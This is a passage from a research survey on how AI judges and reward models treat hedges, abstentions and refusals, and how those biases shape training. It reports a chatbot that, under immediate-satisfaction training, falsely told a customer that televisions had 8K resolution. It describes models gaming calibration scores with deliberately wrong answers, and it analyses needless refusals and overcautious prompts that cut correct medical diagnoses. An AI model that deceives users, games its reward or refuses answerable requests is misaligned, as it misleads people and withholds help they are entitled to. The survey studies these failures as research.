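1. Correct and direct: "It's ammonia."
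2. Correct and hedged: "I'm not sure, but I think it's ammonia."
3. Wrong and hedged: "I'm not sure, but I think it's baking soda."
4. Wrong and direct: "It's baking soda."

In symbols, r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I), where r is the reward, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an expression of uncertainty.

The direct correct answer ranks first because the user can act on it without further checks. The hedged correct answer contains the same fact but leaves the user less sure of it. It still ranks above both wrong answers, since a user who follows it will keep ammonia away from bleach. Of the two wrong answers, the hedged one does less damage because it gives the user a reason to read the label.

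The ≥ sign allows ties, so hedging a correct answer doesn't have to lower its score. It shouldn't lower the score if the judge only has to decide whether the answer is correct, or if the model had good reason for doubt, as with the earlier example of a diagnosis that is only 60% probable. Stating that diagnosis flatly would be overconfident even if it proved correct. The ordering therefore works best for questions that a competent model can settle, and Fein and colleagues limit it to reward models that are capable at the task.

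A judge can also have good reason to give a hedge little credit. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' hedges did not reliably match their internal confidence. If a model writes "I think" before every claim, even those it has no reason to doubt, the phrase gives the user no information.

### EMBER

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) introduced EMBER, the first benchmark of how expressions of certainty and uncertainty affect AI judges. The first part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions, and that people had already marked as correct or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of each answer, one with an expression of certainty such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as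 "I'm not sure, but". Human annotators checked that the new versions read naturally. Each judge then saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether that version was correct.

As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. Its acceptance rate for New Bing's correct answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. Llama 3 8B, a small model, showed a much larger drop, from 95.0% to 47.8% on GPT-4's correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo was barely affected and accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged.

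Hedges also made most judges more accurate on wrong answers. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 88.6% when they included a hedge. A judge that is more likely to reject any hedged answer will also reject more wrong ones, so this increase doesn't show that GPT-4o judged them more carefully. A single accuracy figure that combines correct and wrong answers would hide part of the bias.

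The second part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one wrong response. The judge had to pick the correct response without a reference answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Judge | Both responses plain | Correct one has an expression of certainty | Correct one has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
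| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |

Expressions of certainty also lowered accuracy, though less than hedges did. These judges therefore favoured plain statements over both hedged ones and ones that expressed certainty, and a model would not score better with them by adding "I am confident that" to its answers.

The wording hardly affected people's accuracy. Nine annotators, three for each wording, judged 100 of the factual answers against the reference. They were right 87.3% of the time with both plain answers and expressions of certainty, and 87.0% of the time with hedges.

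Lee and colleagues also tested whether hedges could change the ranking of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8%. The two responses could both be correct or both be wrong, so the judge may often have used the hedge to choose between equally good responses. The test also exaggerates how much hedging would lower a well-calibrated model's win rate, because such a model would hedge only when its answer was uncertain.

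### The same answers in four languages

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, expected to find the same penalty in other languages, and at first they did. In a pilot with 80 answers to five questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of 20 direct correct answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 hedged ones (60%). When the researchers read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were so unnatural or ambiguous that the judge could have misread them.

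They rewrote the sentence templates and built a much larger benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, from 320 short factual questions. Each question appears in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In each language, it has a correct and a wrong answer, each in a direct and a hedged version, for a total of 5,120 items. Automatic checks flagged 101 items as possibly faulty, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

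In pointwise judging, the penalty disappeared. GPT-4o-mini, which again saw a reference answer, accepted 99.84% of the direct correct answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors came from a question whose answer key counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon, and none of the ten seemed related to hedging. The new templates may not be the only reason for the change, since the researchers also went from five questions to 320. The task may also have been too easy to reveal a small penalty.

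In pairwise judging, GPT-4o-mini had to pick the more correct of two answers or declare a tie. The researchers randomised the order of the answers.

| Pair | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Direct answer wrong, hedged answer correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the right verdict was a tie, but the judge almost always chose the direct one. The judge declared 1,134 ties between wrong answers, so a general reluctance to declare ties can't explain this. Datta and Baitalik conclude that the judge used assertive wording as a tie-breaker.

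This preference breaks the judge's instructions but not the four-step ordering, which allows a direct correct answer to rank above a hedged one. For a simple question with a well-known answer, the direct answer may well be better. Under the ordering, a hedged wrong answer should do at least as well as a direct wrong one, but when both answers were wrong and the judge picked a winner, it chose the direct one about four times as often. However, when the direct answer was wrong and the hedged one was correct, the direct answer won only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

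Datta and Baitalik used one judge with one prompt and had no human ratings for comparison. They also point out that on short factual questions, a direct answer looks more like the reference answer, which may be why the judge preferred it. They therefore don't claim that AI judges are biased against hedging in general.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested newer judges on a harder version of the last comparison. They used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. A language model rewrote the wrong answers to sound certain ("It is definitively established that") and the correct ones to sound doubtful ("It is possible that"). Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Their main results don't include the same answers in neutral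 wording, so the judges might have made some of these errors anyway.

A warning about confident wording raised the two weaker judges' accuracy to 96.4% and 96.0%. But the correct answer was always the hedged one, so a judge could also have improved just by favouring hedges after the warning. Fake citations misled the judges far more than a confident tone did. When the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 51.0%.

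### Reward models and confident errors

Confident wording overrides correctness much more often in reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five small open reward models on four sets of questions covering maths, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. Direct answers began with "The answer is", and hedged answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

The reward models usually scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged one, when they should have done the reverse. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored the hedged wrong answer higher on only 0.7% of the maths questions and 2.4% of the academic ones. Hedged wrong answers usually scored higher in only one of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, where a reward model from the research institute AllenAI scored them higher on 62.6% of the general-knowledge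 questions in PlausibleQA.

Many correct answers also lost to wrong ones because of a hedge. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose a hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

The reward model's preference for directness had little to do with whether it could answer the question itself. On academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could answer the question and 98.6% of the time when it got the question wrong, even though there was more reason to prefer a hedge in the second case.

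To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues changed how the reward model computes its score. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers and for otherwise identical direct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. Just before the model turns an activation h into a score, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

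h′ = h − (p · h) p

If h and p each had only two numbers, h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0) would give h′ = (0, 4). The first number, which represents hedging here, becomes zero, and the second stays the same. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model.

The correction nearly removed the average penalty for hedging a correct answer, leaving between −3.6 and 1.8 points depending on the model. It also made the preference for directness depend on whether the model could answer the question correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the direct version on 65.4% of the academic questions it could answer, but on 33.7% of those it got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

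A related experiment shows that such a correction can also remove useful information. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and noted which version a reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between this preferred confidence level and whether the reward model had identified the correct answer to that question. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35, so developers would have to tune the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not examine what language models learn from these biases in training.

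### Hedges in image descriptions

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) found a preference for hedged wording in a different task. They analysed VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V rated responses to questions about images. To rule out length as the cause, they used only pairs of responses whose word counts differed by at most 15%. The preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be" and "possibly", as the rejected ones (2,664 against 1,794).

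Preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in how many hedges they had. At least one hedge appeared in 60.6% of preferred responses and 55.5% of rejected ones. The count includes words such as "suggesting" and "indicating", which may mark an interpretation of the image more than doubt about it, but leaving out all forms of "suggest" and "indicate" only reduces the ratio from 1.48 to 1.44.

GPT-4V may have preferred those responses because they were more accurate and happened to contain more hedges. To label pairs without an AI judge, Liang and colleagues developed a score for how well the image supports a response. In pairs labelled with this score, the preferred responses had only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. This suggests that accuracy doesn't explain GPT-4V's preference, if the score measures accuracy well.

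The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs labelled by AI judges. After training, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges. These are raw counts, so longer responses may account for part of the increase. On one benchmark, however, the share of responses with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

They also edited 96 of the untrained model's responses and gave both versions to newer judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited versions slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on original averages of 2.1 to 2.4. However, the edits added an opening phrase ("Based on the visual information in the image") and a sentence of filler as well as hedges, so the increase can't be attributed to the hedges alone.

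### Why the results differ

A reference answer seems to help a judge ignore hedging. GPT-4o-mini had one and almost never let confident wording override correctness, while the reward models had none and often did. But GPT-4o also had a reference in the first part of EMBER and still rejected many hedged correct answers. Those answers were harder to match to the reference. For example, the benchmark counts "the early 20th century" as correct although the reference says "1930s". Some hedges were also very strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". A hedge may change the verdict when the judge is already unsure whether an answer matches.

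The judging format also matters, but not consistently. GPT-4o-mini showed its preference only in pairwise judging, whereas in EMBER hedges affected GPT-4o more when it judged one answer at a time. But GPT-4o-mini's strong preference appeared when both answers were correct, while every pair in EMBER's second part had one correct and one wrong answer, so the judge could go by correctness, which matters more than tone.

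The opposite result for images may come from what the judge checks for. A judge looking for invented objects can easily fault "there is a dog" when the image has no dog, but "there appears to be a dog" is a weaker claim. A hedge offers no such protection on a short factual question, because the judge only checks whether the answer matches. Anthropic's crowdworkers similarly rewarded evasive replies when asked which response was more harmless. This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies asked a judge different questions about the same answers.

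### Medical and crisis advice

In medical advice, a hedge can be part of a good answer or a way to avoid giving one. If a patient's symptoms fit two conditions that only a blood test can tell apart, a good answer mentions both and recommends the test. "Please consult a doctor" on its own tells the patient much less. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives false certainty a 1, a generic hedge a 2, and confidence in proportion to the evidence a 4.

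*MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, separately scores how far a response avoids the question and how many disclaimers it contains. A response that ends with a brief disclaimer can therefore still get credit for a full answer. Developers can also reward justified hedges in training. In an example from *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression, and an answer loses 10 points if it claims the tea works as well as antidepressants. The original model overstated the evidence. After training, the model avoided that claim and described the evidence as limited.

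An AI judge can also be too strict about confidence. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had four models answer medical questions, many of which lacked important details. GPT-5.4-nano then judged whether each answer was unsafely overconfident. An answer met this definition if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment without enough information and neither acknowledged the gap nor asked for more. This criterion is close to the standard for a sound response because it depends on the information the model had, not on whether the diagnosis proved correct.

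GPT-5.4-nano applied the standard too harshly. It rated 44% of a sample of 120 answers unsafe, while only 6.7% were rated unsafe by a majority of the physicians who reviewed them. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was more lenient. Across 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, while Sonnet rated only 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano rated safe. Two physicians reviewed 46 of these disputed answers and agreed with Sonnet on all of them. Afrasyab had excluded a third physician's ratings of that set as unreliable.

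The choice of judge also changed how much a cautious prompt seemed to help. The prompt included instructions to list the available and missing evidence and to avoid giving a definite diagnosis or treatment when information was insufficient. With the prompt, the measured rate of unsafe answers fell by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by only 13.1 points when Sonnet was.

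Neither figure penalizes too much caution, because this measure counts an abstention as safe even when the question is answerable. Afrasyab therefore also tested 330 cases with complete information. The cautious prompt cut correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% and raised abstentions from 12.7% to 46.4%. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by only 2 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 75% to 17%. A single AI judge scored these diagnoses and no physician checked its verdicts, so the exact figures are provisional. Afrasyab's own company funded the study.

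The difference between a hedge and an evasion is especially important when a user is in crisis. A helpline number can accompany a supportive reply or replace it. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, counts referrals and disclaimers as deferral only when they replace a substantive response. A judge that only checks for a helpline number would miss this distinction.

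Some judges fail even to account for what a reply contains. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a Llama 3.3 70B judge marked 55 of 65 replies as missing a crisis resource, although all 65 contained one. When asked only to extract facts from the replies, the same model found the resource in 54 of those 55. The model could evidently recognise the resource but did not use that information in its overall verdict.

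*DistressBench* (2026) instead has three AI judges give a yes-or-no verdict on each specific criterion and takes the majority verdict. The panel agreed with individual clinicians (kappa 0.73) more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.64). But the researchers had picked this panel as the best of 455 using the same labels, so its agreement on new cases may be lower.

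## What do models learn when only their answers are scored?

Models learn to give the answers that score highest, so they also learn any bias in the scoring. When "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, so training pushes models towards guessing. Developers can change this by changing the scoring, but experiments from 2026 show that it is hard to make a model abstain at the intended rate. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions, so applying it to refusals of risky requests requires inference.

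### How a judge's bias becomes behaviour

Suppose a judge scores every response by its true quality on a 10-point scale, but adds a bonus b if the response is a refusal. The best answer to a request deserves A points and the best refusal deserves R. Training favours the refusal whenever R + b > A, so the bonus changes the winner only when the answer is better than the refusal by less than b.

In an invented example, a user asks whether two cleaners are safe to mix, and the model is 70% sure that they are not. A hedged answer deserves 8 points and a refusal deserves 5. If the refusal gets a bonus of 2.5, it scores 7.5 and the answer still scores higher. If the bonus is 3.5, the refusal scores 8.5 and training favours it, although the answer deserves three more points.

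A small bonus for refusing does limited damage because it changes the outcome only in close cases. Suppose that over 1,000 requests, the answer's advantage over a refusal is spread evenly from −5 to 5 points. A bonus of 1 point produces 100 needless refusals that lose an average of half a point of quality each, or 50 points in total. Doubling the bonus to 2 points produces 200 needless refusals that lose an average of one point each, or 200 points in total, which is four times as much.

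Training rarely makes a model always give the highest-scoring response, because common methods also penalize it for moving far from its starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of such training. The probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A refusal bonus of b therefore multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(b/β). If a model trained with an unbiased judge would refuse 10% of the time, a bonus twice as large as β multiplies those odds by about 7.4 and raises the refusal rate to 45%. The rate can rise this much even if an answer would still score higher than a refusal.

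Outcome bias can give refusals an advantage even if the judge has no preference for them. Suppose a judge takes 5 points off a sound answer whenever the log includes an injury, and injuries follow 2% of sound answers. Sound answers then lose 0.1 points on average. If the log ends after a refusal, refusals lose nothing, which has the same effect as giving them a 0.1-point bonus.

A penalty on hedges, like the one Fein and colleagues found in reward models, works the same way. If the judge takes h points off every hedged answer, training favours the flat version whenever the hedge improves the answer by less than h. In the cleaners example, a flat warning deserves 7 points, one less than the hedged answer, because the model is only 70% sure. The table shows the effects of each bias alone and of both together.

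| Response | True quality | Refusal bonus of 2.5 | Hedge penalty of 1.5 | Both biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Flat answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Refusal | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

With both biases, the judge reverses the correct order of the three responses. With the refusal bonus alone, it would still rank the hedged answer first. The real size of these biases is uncertain. Pasch found that GPT-4o was more lenient towards ethical refusals than users were, but users' votes don't measure true quality, so the data don't give a value for b.

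### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A grader that scores only correctness can discourage abstention even if it has no bias towards particular wording. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model's best guess has a probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever c is above 0. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday still earns an average of 1/365 of a point by guessing a date.

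Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI judges. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts. Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models that do well on them.

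One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability c of being correct then earns c − (1 − c)L on average by answering, which is above zero only when c > L/(1 + L). A developer who wants a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set the penalty L to t/(1 − t).

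For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. At 70%, it should abstain, because answering would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At exactly 75%, both choices earn 0 on average. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), corrects it to 3. The later version also notes that a developer can get the same behaviour by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

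Individual scores still depend on luck under this rule. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 50% sure should abstain. If it guesses anyway and happens to be right, it earns 1 point, whereas abstaining earns 0. The rule works over many questions because luck evens out and such guesses lose an average of 1 point each.

The right threshold depends on the stakes, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Without a stated penalty, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini leads on accuracy alone, but if one point were deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would lead with −4.8 points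 per 100 questions against −56.2. When the prompt said that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini also guessed and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

They also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four leading models they tested, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the same method raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who selects for accuracy alone would therefore reject this method, even though it makes the model more reliable.

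### Rewarding abstention in training

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of score to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward r that the researchers varied. If a model has probability c of being right, answering earns 2c − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns only when c > (1 + r)/2. The table gives this threshold and the percentage of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

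| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row fits the theory. Each question has four possible answers, so a random guess is right 25% of the time and the model has no reason to abstain. At the highest reward, Qwen's share of wrong answers fell by about 17 percentage points from its level before training, but its share of right answers fell by about as much.

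Granite stopped answering altogether when the reward for abstaining was 0.3, although some of its answers would still have been worth giving. At a reward of 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the 65% threshold. Doing the same at 0.3 would have earned it about 0.32 points per question, against 0.30 for always abstaining. Preserving the right answers would therefore have raised its score very little. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

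Training can also fail to teach a model to abstain. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, and this didn't increase when abstaining earned a reward of −0.25 and an error earned −1. Reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. The researchers then added an earlier training stage, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". With this stage added and a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 39% of the maths problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers fell from 46% to 35%.

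A model can make fewer errors after such training without getting better at abstaining on the right questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, studied TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They compared it with filters that withhold the original model's least confident answers, set to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, and on 84.6% of those the best filter withheld. TruthRL had a lower error rate mainly because training had also improved its answers.

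Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone, scoring anything other than a right answer −1, and afterwards added a separate filter to select which answers reach the user. At the same answer rate, the error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. So penalizing abstention in training need not lead to a system that guesses when unsure, provided its answers are filtered separately.

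The filter is also easier to adjust because developers can change its threshold without retraining the model. TruthRL's answer rate barely moved when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% after a small change in the reward. Neither result suggests that an abstention reward gives developers precise control.

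### Stated confidence

A model can also hedge by stating how confident it is in its answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that rewarding accurate confidence can backfire. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, deducts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time loses 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing.

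Adding 1 point for a right answer removes this incentive. The honest 60% answer then earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. Tan and colleagues found that models exploit badly designed scores on some questions in practical datasets, and that well-designed scores resist this. They also prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule over a range of thresholds gives a score without the flaw. A developer can therefore reward justified hedges by looking only at answers and results.

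A model that reports its confidence accurately may still fail to act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and offered 0 points for abstaining. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

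The gap was large on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. With penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% but followed the rule only 19% of the time. When the researchers used its stated confidence to apply the rule for it, its score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0. All ten models in this comparison improved this way, but none reached 0, the score for always abstaining. Some were still wrong too often when they said they were nearly certain.

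Kalai and colleagues found more flexibility in the four models they tested, which abstained more often as the stated stakes rose, though all four scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9. The two studies used different questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain the difference. Right-or-wrong scoring would encourage a habit of answering regardless of the stakes, but neither study shows that this scoring caused it.

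### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Suppose a developer notices that the model in the cleaners example refuses too often, and removes the refusal bonus. The hedge penalty remains, so the flat answer now scores higher than the hedged one, 7 points to 6.5. The model stops refusing needlessly, but it becomes overconfident instead of giving the hedged answer, which was the best of the three.

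Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they produced a case of it when they trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. At the highest penalty, the average response was 170 tokens instead of 204, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on the open-ended questions in TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

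Hedges add words, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. The experiment did not involve refusals, so the claim that a correction for refusals would push a model towards overconfidence is an inference. Whether it holds depends on the judge's other biases.

Developers often test such corrections on a fixed set of responses, where the bias may appear to be gone. But the trained model writes new responses, and these may exploit a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the fixed set alone can always tell a successful correction from the substitution of one bias for another. Developers also have to examine what the trained model writes and measure features they did not try to change. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reports enough evidence to rule out substitution. One of these works describes the subtraction method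 of Fein and colleagues, which improved results with four of five reward models in a new test.

### When scoring outcomes works well

Outcome-based supervision can still teach sound decisions, because luck matters less over a whole training run than in a single case. Suppose one diagnosis is right for 60% of patients with the same symptoms and another is right for 30%. If each correct diagnosis earns one point, the first earns about 600 points over 1,000 patients and the second about 300, so training favours the better diagnosis even though it is sometimes wrong. But this works only if the score also gives a sensible value to abstentions and refusals, and the developer can observe the results of every option.

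OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. It avoids the second requirement by scoring the content of the response instead of later events. The method is part of a broader shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, which *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI trained either to comply or to refuse. They asked it twice for the same details of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material. o3 answered fully when the request sounded like a technical exercise and refused when the wording was blunter.

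To test the new method, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content policy, assessed responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of responses safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. An AI judge's helpfulness scores rose only slightly for harmless requests but by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

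These results are good evidence that the model's refusals became more useful, but weaker evidence that needless refusals became rarer. The main results include the helpfulness of safe responses but not a separate rate of over-refusal. A flat refusal gets the lowest helpfulness rating, so fewer needless refusals would raise the average for harmless requests, but so would better answers. The reward also may not account for all of the improvement, because the model learned from examples of reasoning about the policy before the reinforcement stage, a method based on deliberative alignment. In the safe-completion version, these examples also taught it to give limited answers instead of only complying or refusing.

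The method still depends on unbiased scores. Suppose a sound answer should score 1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, but the safety model gives it only 0.6 because it looks risky. Its reward falls from 0.9 to 0.54. A refusal that offers good alternatives and scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness would then earn a higher reward, 0.6.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated later events as the outcome. In the main experiment, a simulated customer, who might want a television with 8K resolution, talks to a shopping chatbot and then chooses one of three products or none. The chatbot sees a table of product features that the customer cannot see. In ordinary training, the rater scores the conversation immediately, but in the new method the rater first sees a simulation of whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A larger language model plays the rater and simulates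 the results.

Liang and colleagues measured the customer's actual benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on its price. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit fell below 0. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With simulated consequences, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the chatbot correctly said that no television met the requirement. Using simulated consequences also worked better in simulations of restaurant and course advice, and in a study with human participants.

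Liang and colleagues argue that this works because a chatbot can raise a customer's expectations but cannot change the simulated product. The rater has not seen the product table, so a disappointing purchase is fair evidence that the chatbot gave bad advice. It is weaker evidence when the table doesn't specify a feature. If the chatbot honestly says that the feature isn't specified, and the customer buys the product anyway and is disappointed, a rater who marks the chatbot down is showing outcome bias by penalizing sound advice.

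Simulation could also supply outcomes that are missing for refusals, by showing what might have happened after both a refusal and an answer. But the simulated events are only as reliable as the model generating them, and a rater who sees one simulated injury might forget the hundreds of people who would have used the same answer safely. Liang and colleagues tested only advice about products, restaurants and courses, so their results don't show whether raters would judge refusals of risky requests better after seeing simulated consequences.

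## Does judging the reasoning work better?

Judging the reasoning can reveal errors behind a correct answer, but only if the judge can tell good reasoning from bad. AI judges can often do this in mathematics, but they are much worse at comparing research proposals, which have no answer key. There is little direct evidence on refusals. Experiments suggest that people who must justify how they make decisions may write better explanations without making better decisions.

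### People who answer for their process or their results

In psychology, accountability means that people expect to justify what they think or do to someone else. An evaluator judges how they reached a decision under process accountability, and only the result under outcome accountability. These resemble process-based and outcome-based supervision of language models, so the human experiments give a rough idea of what to expect from each.

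Early laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability, according to Patil, Vieider and Tetlock's *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people held accountable for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning ones closer to how often they were right. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but gives no guidance. In other studies, process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and made them less likely to keep investing in a failing project.

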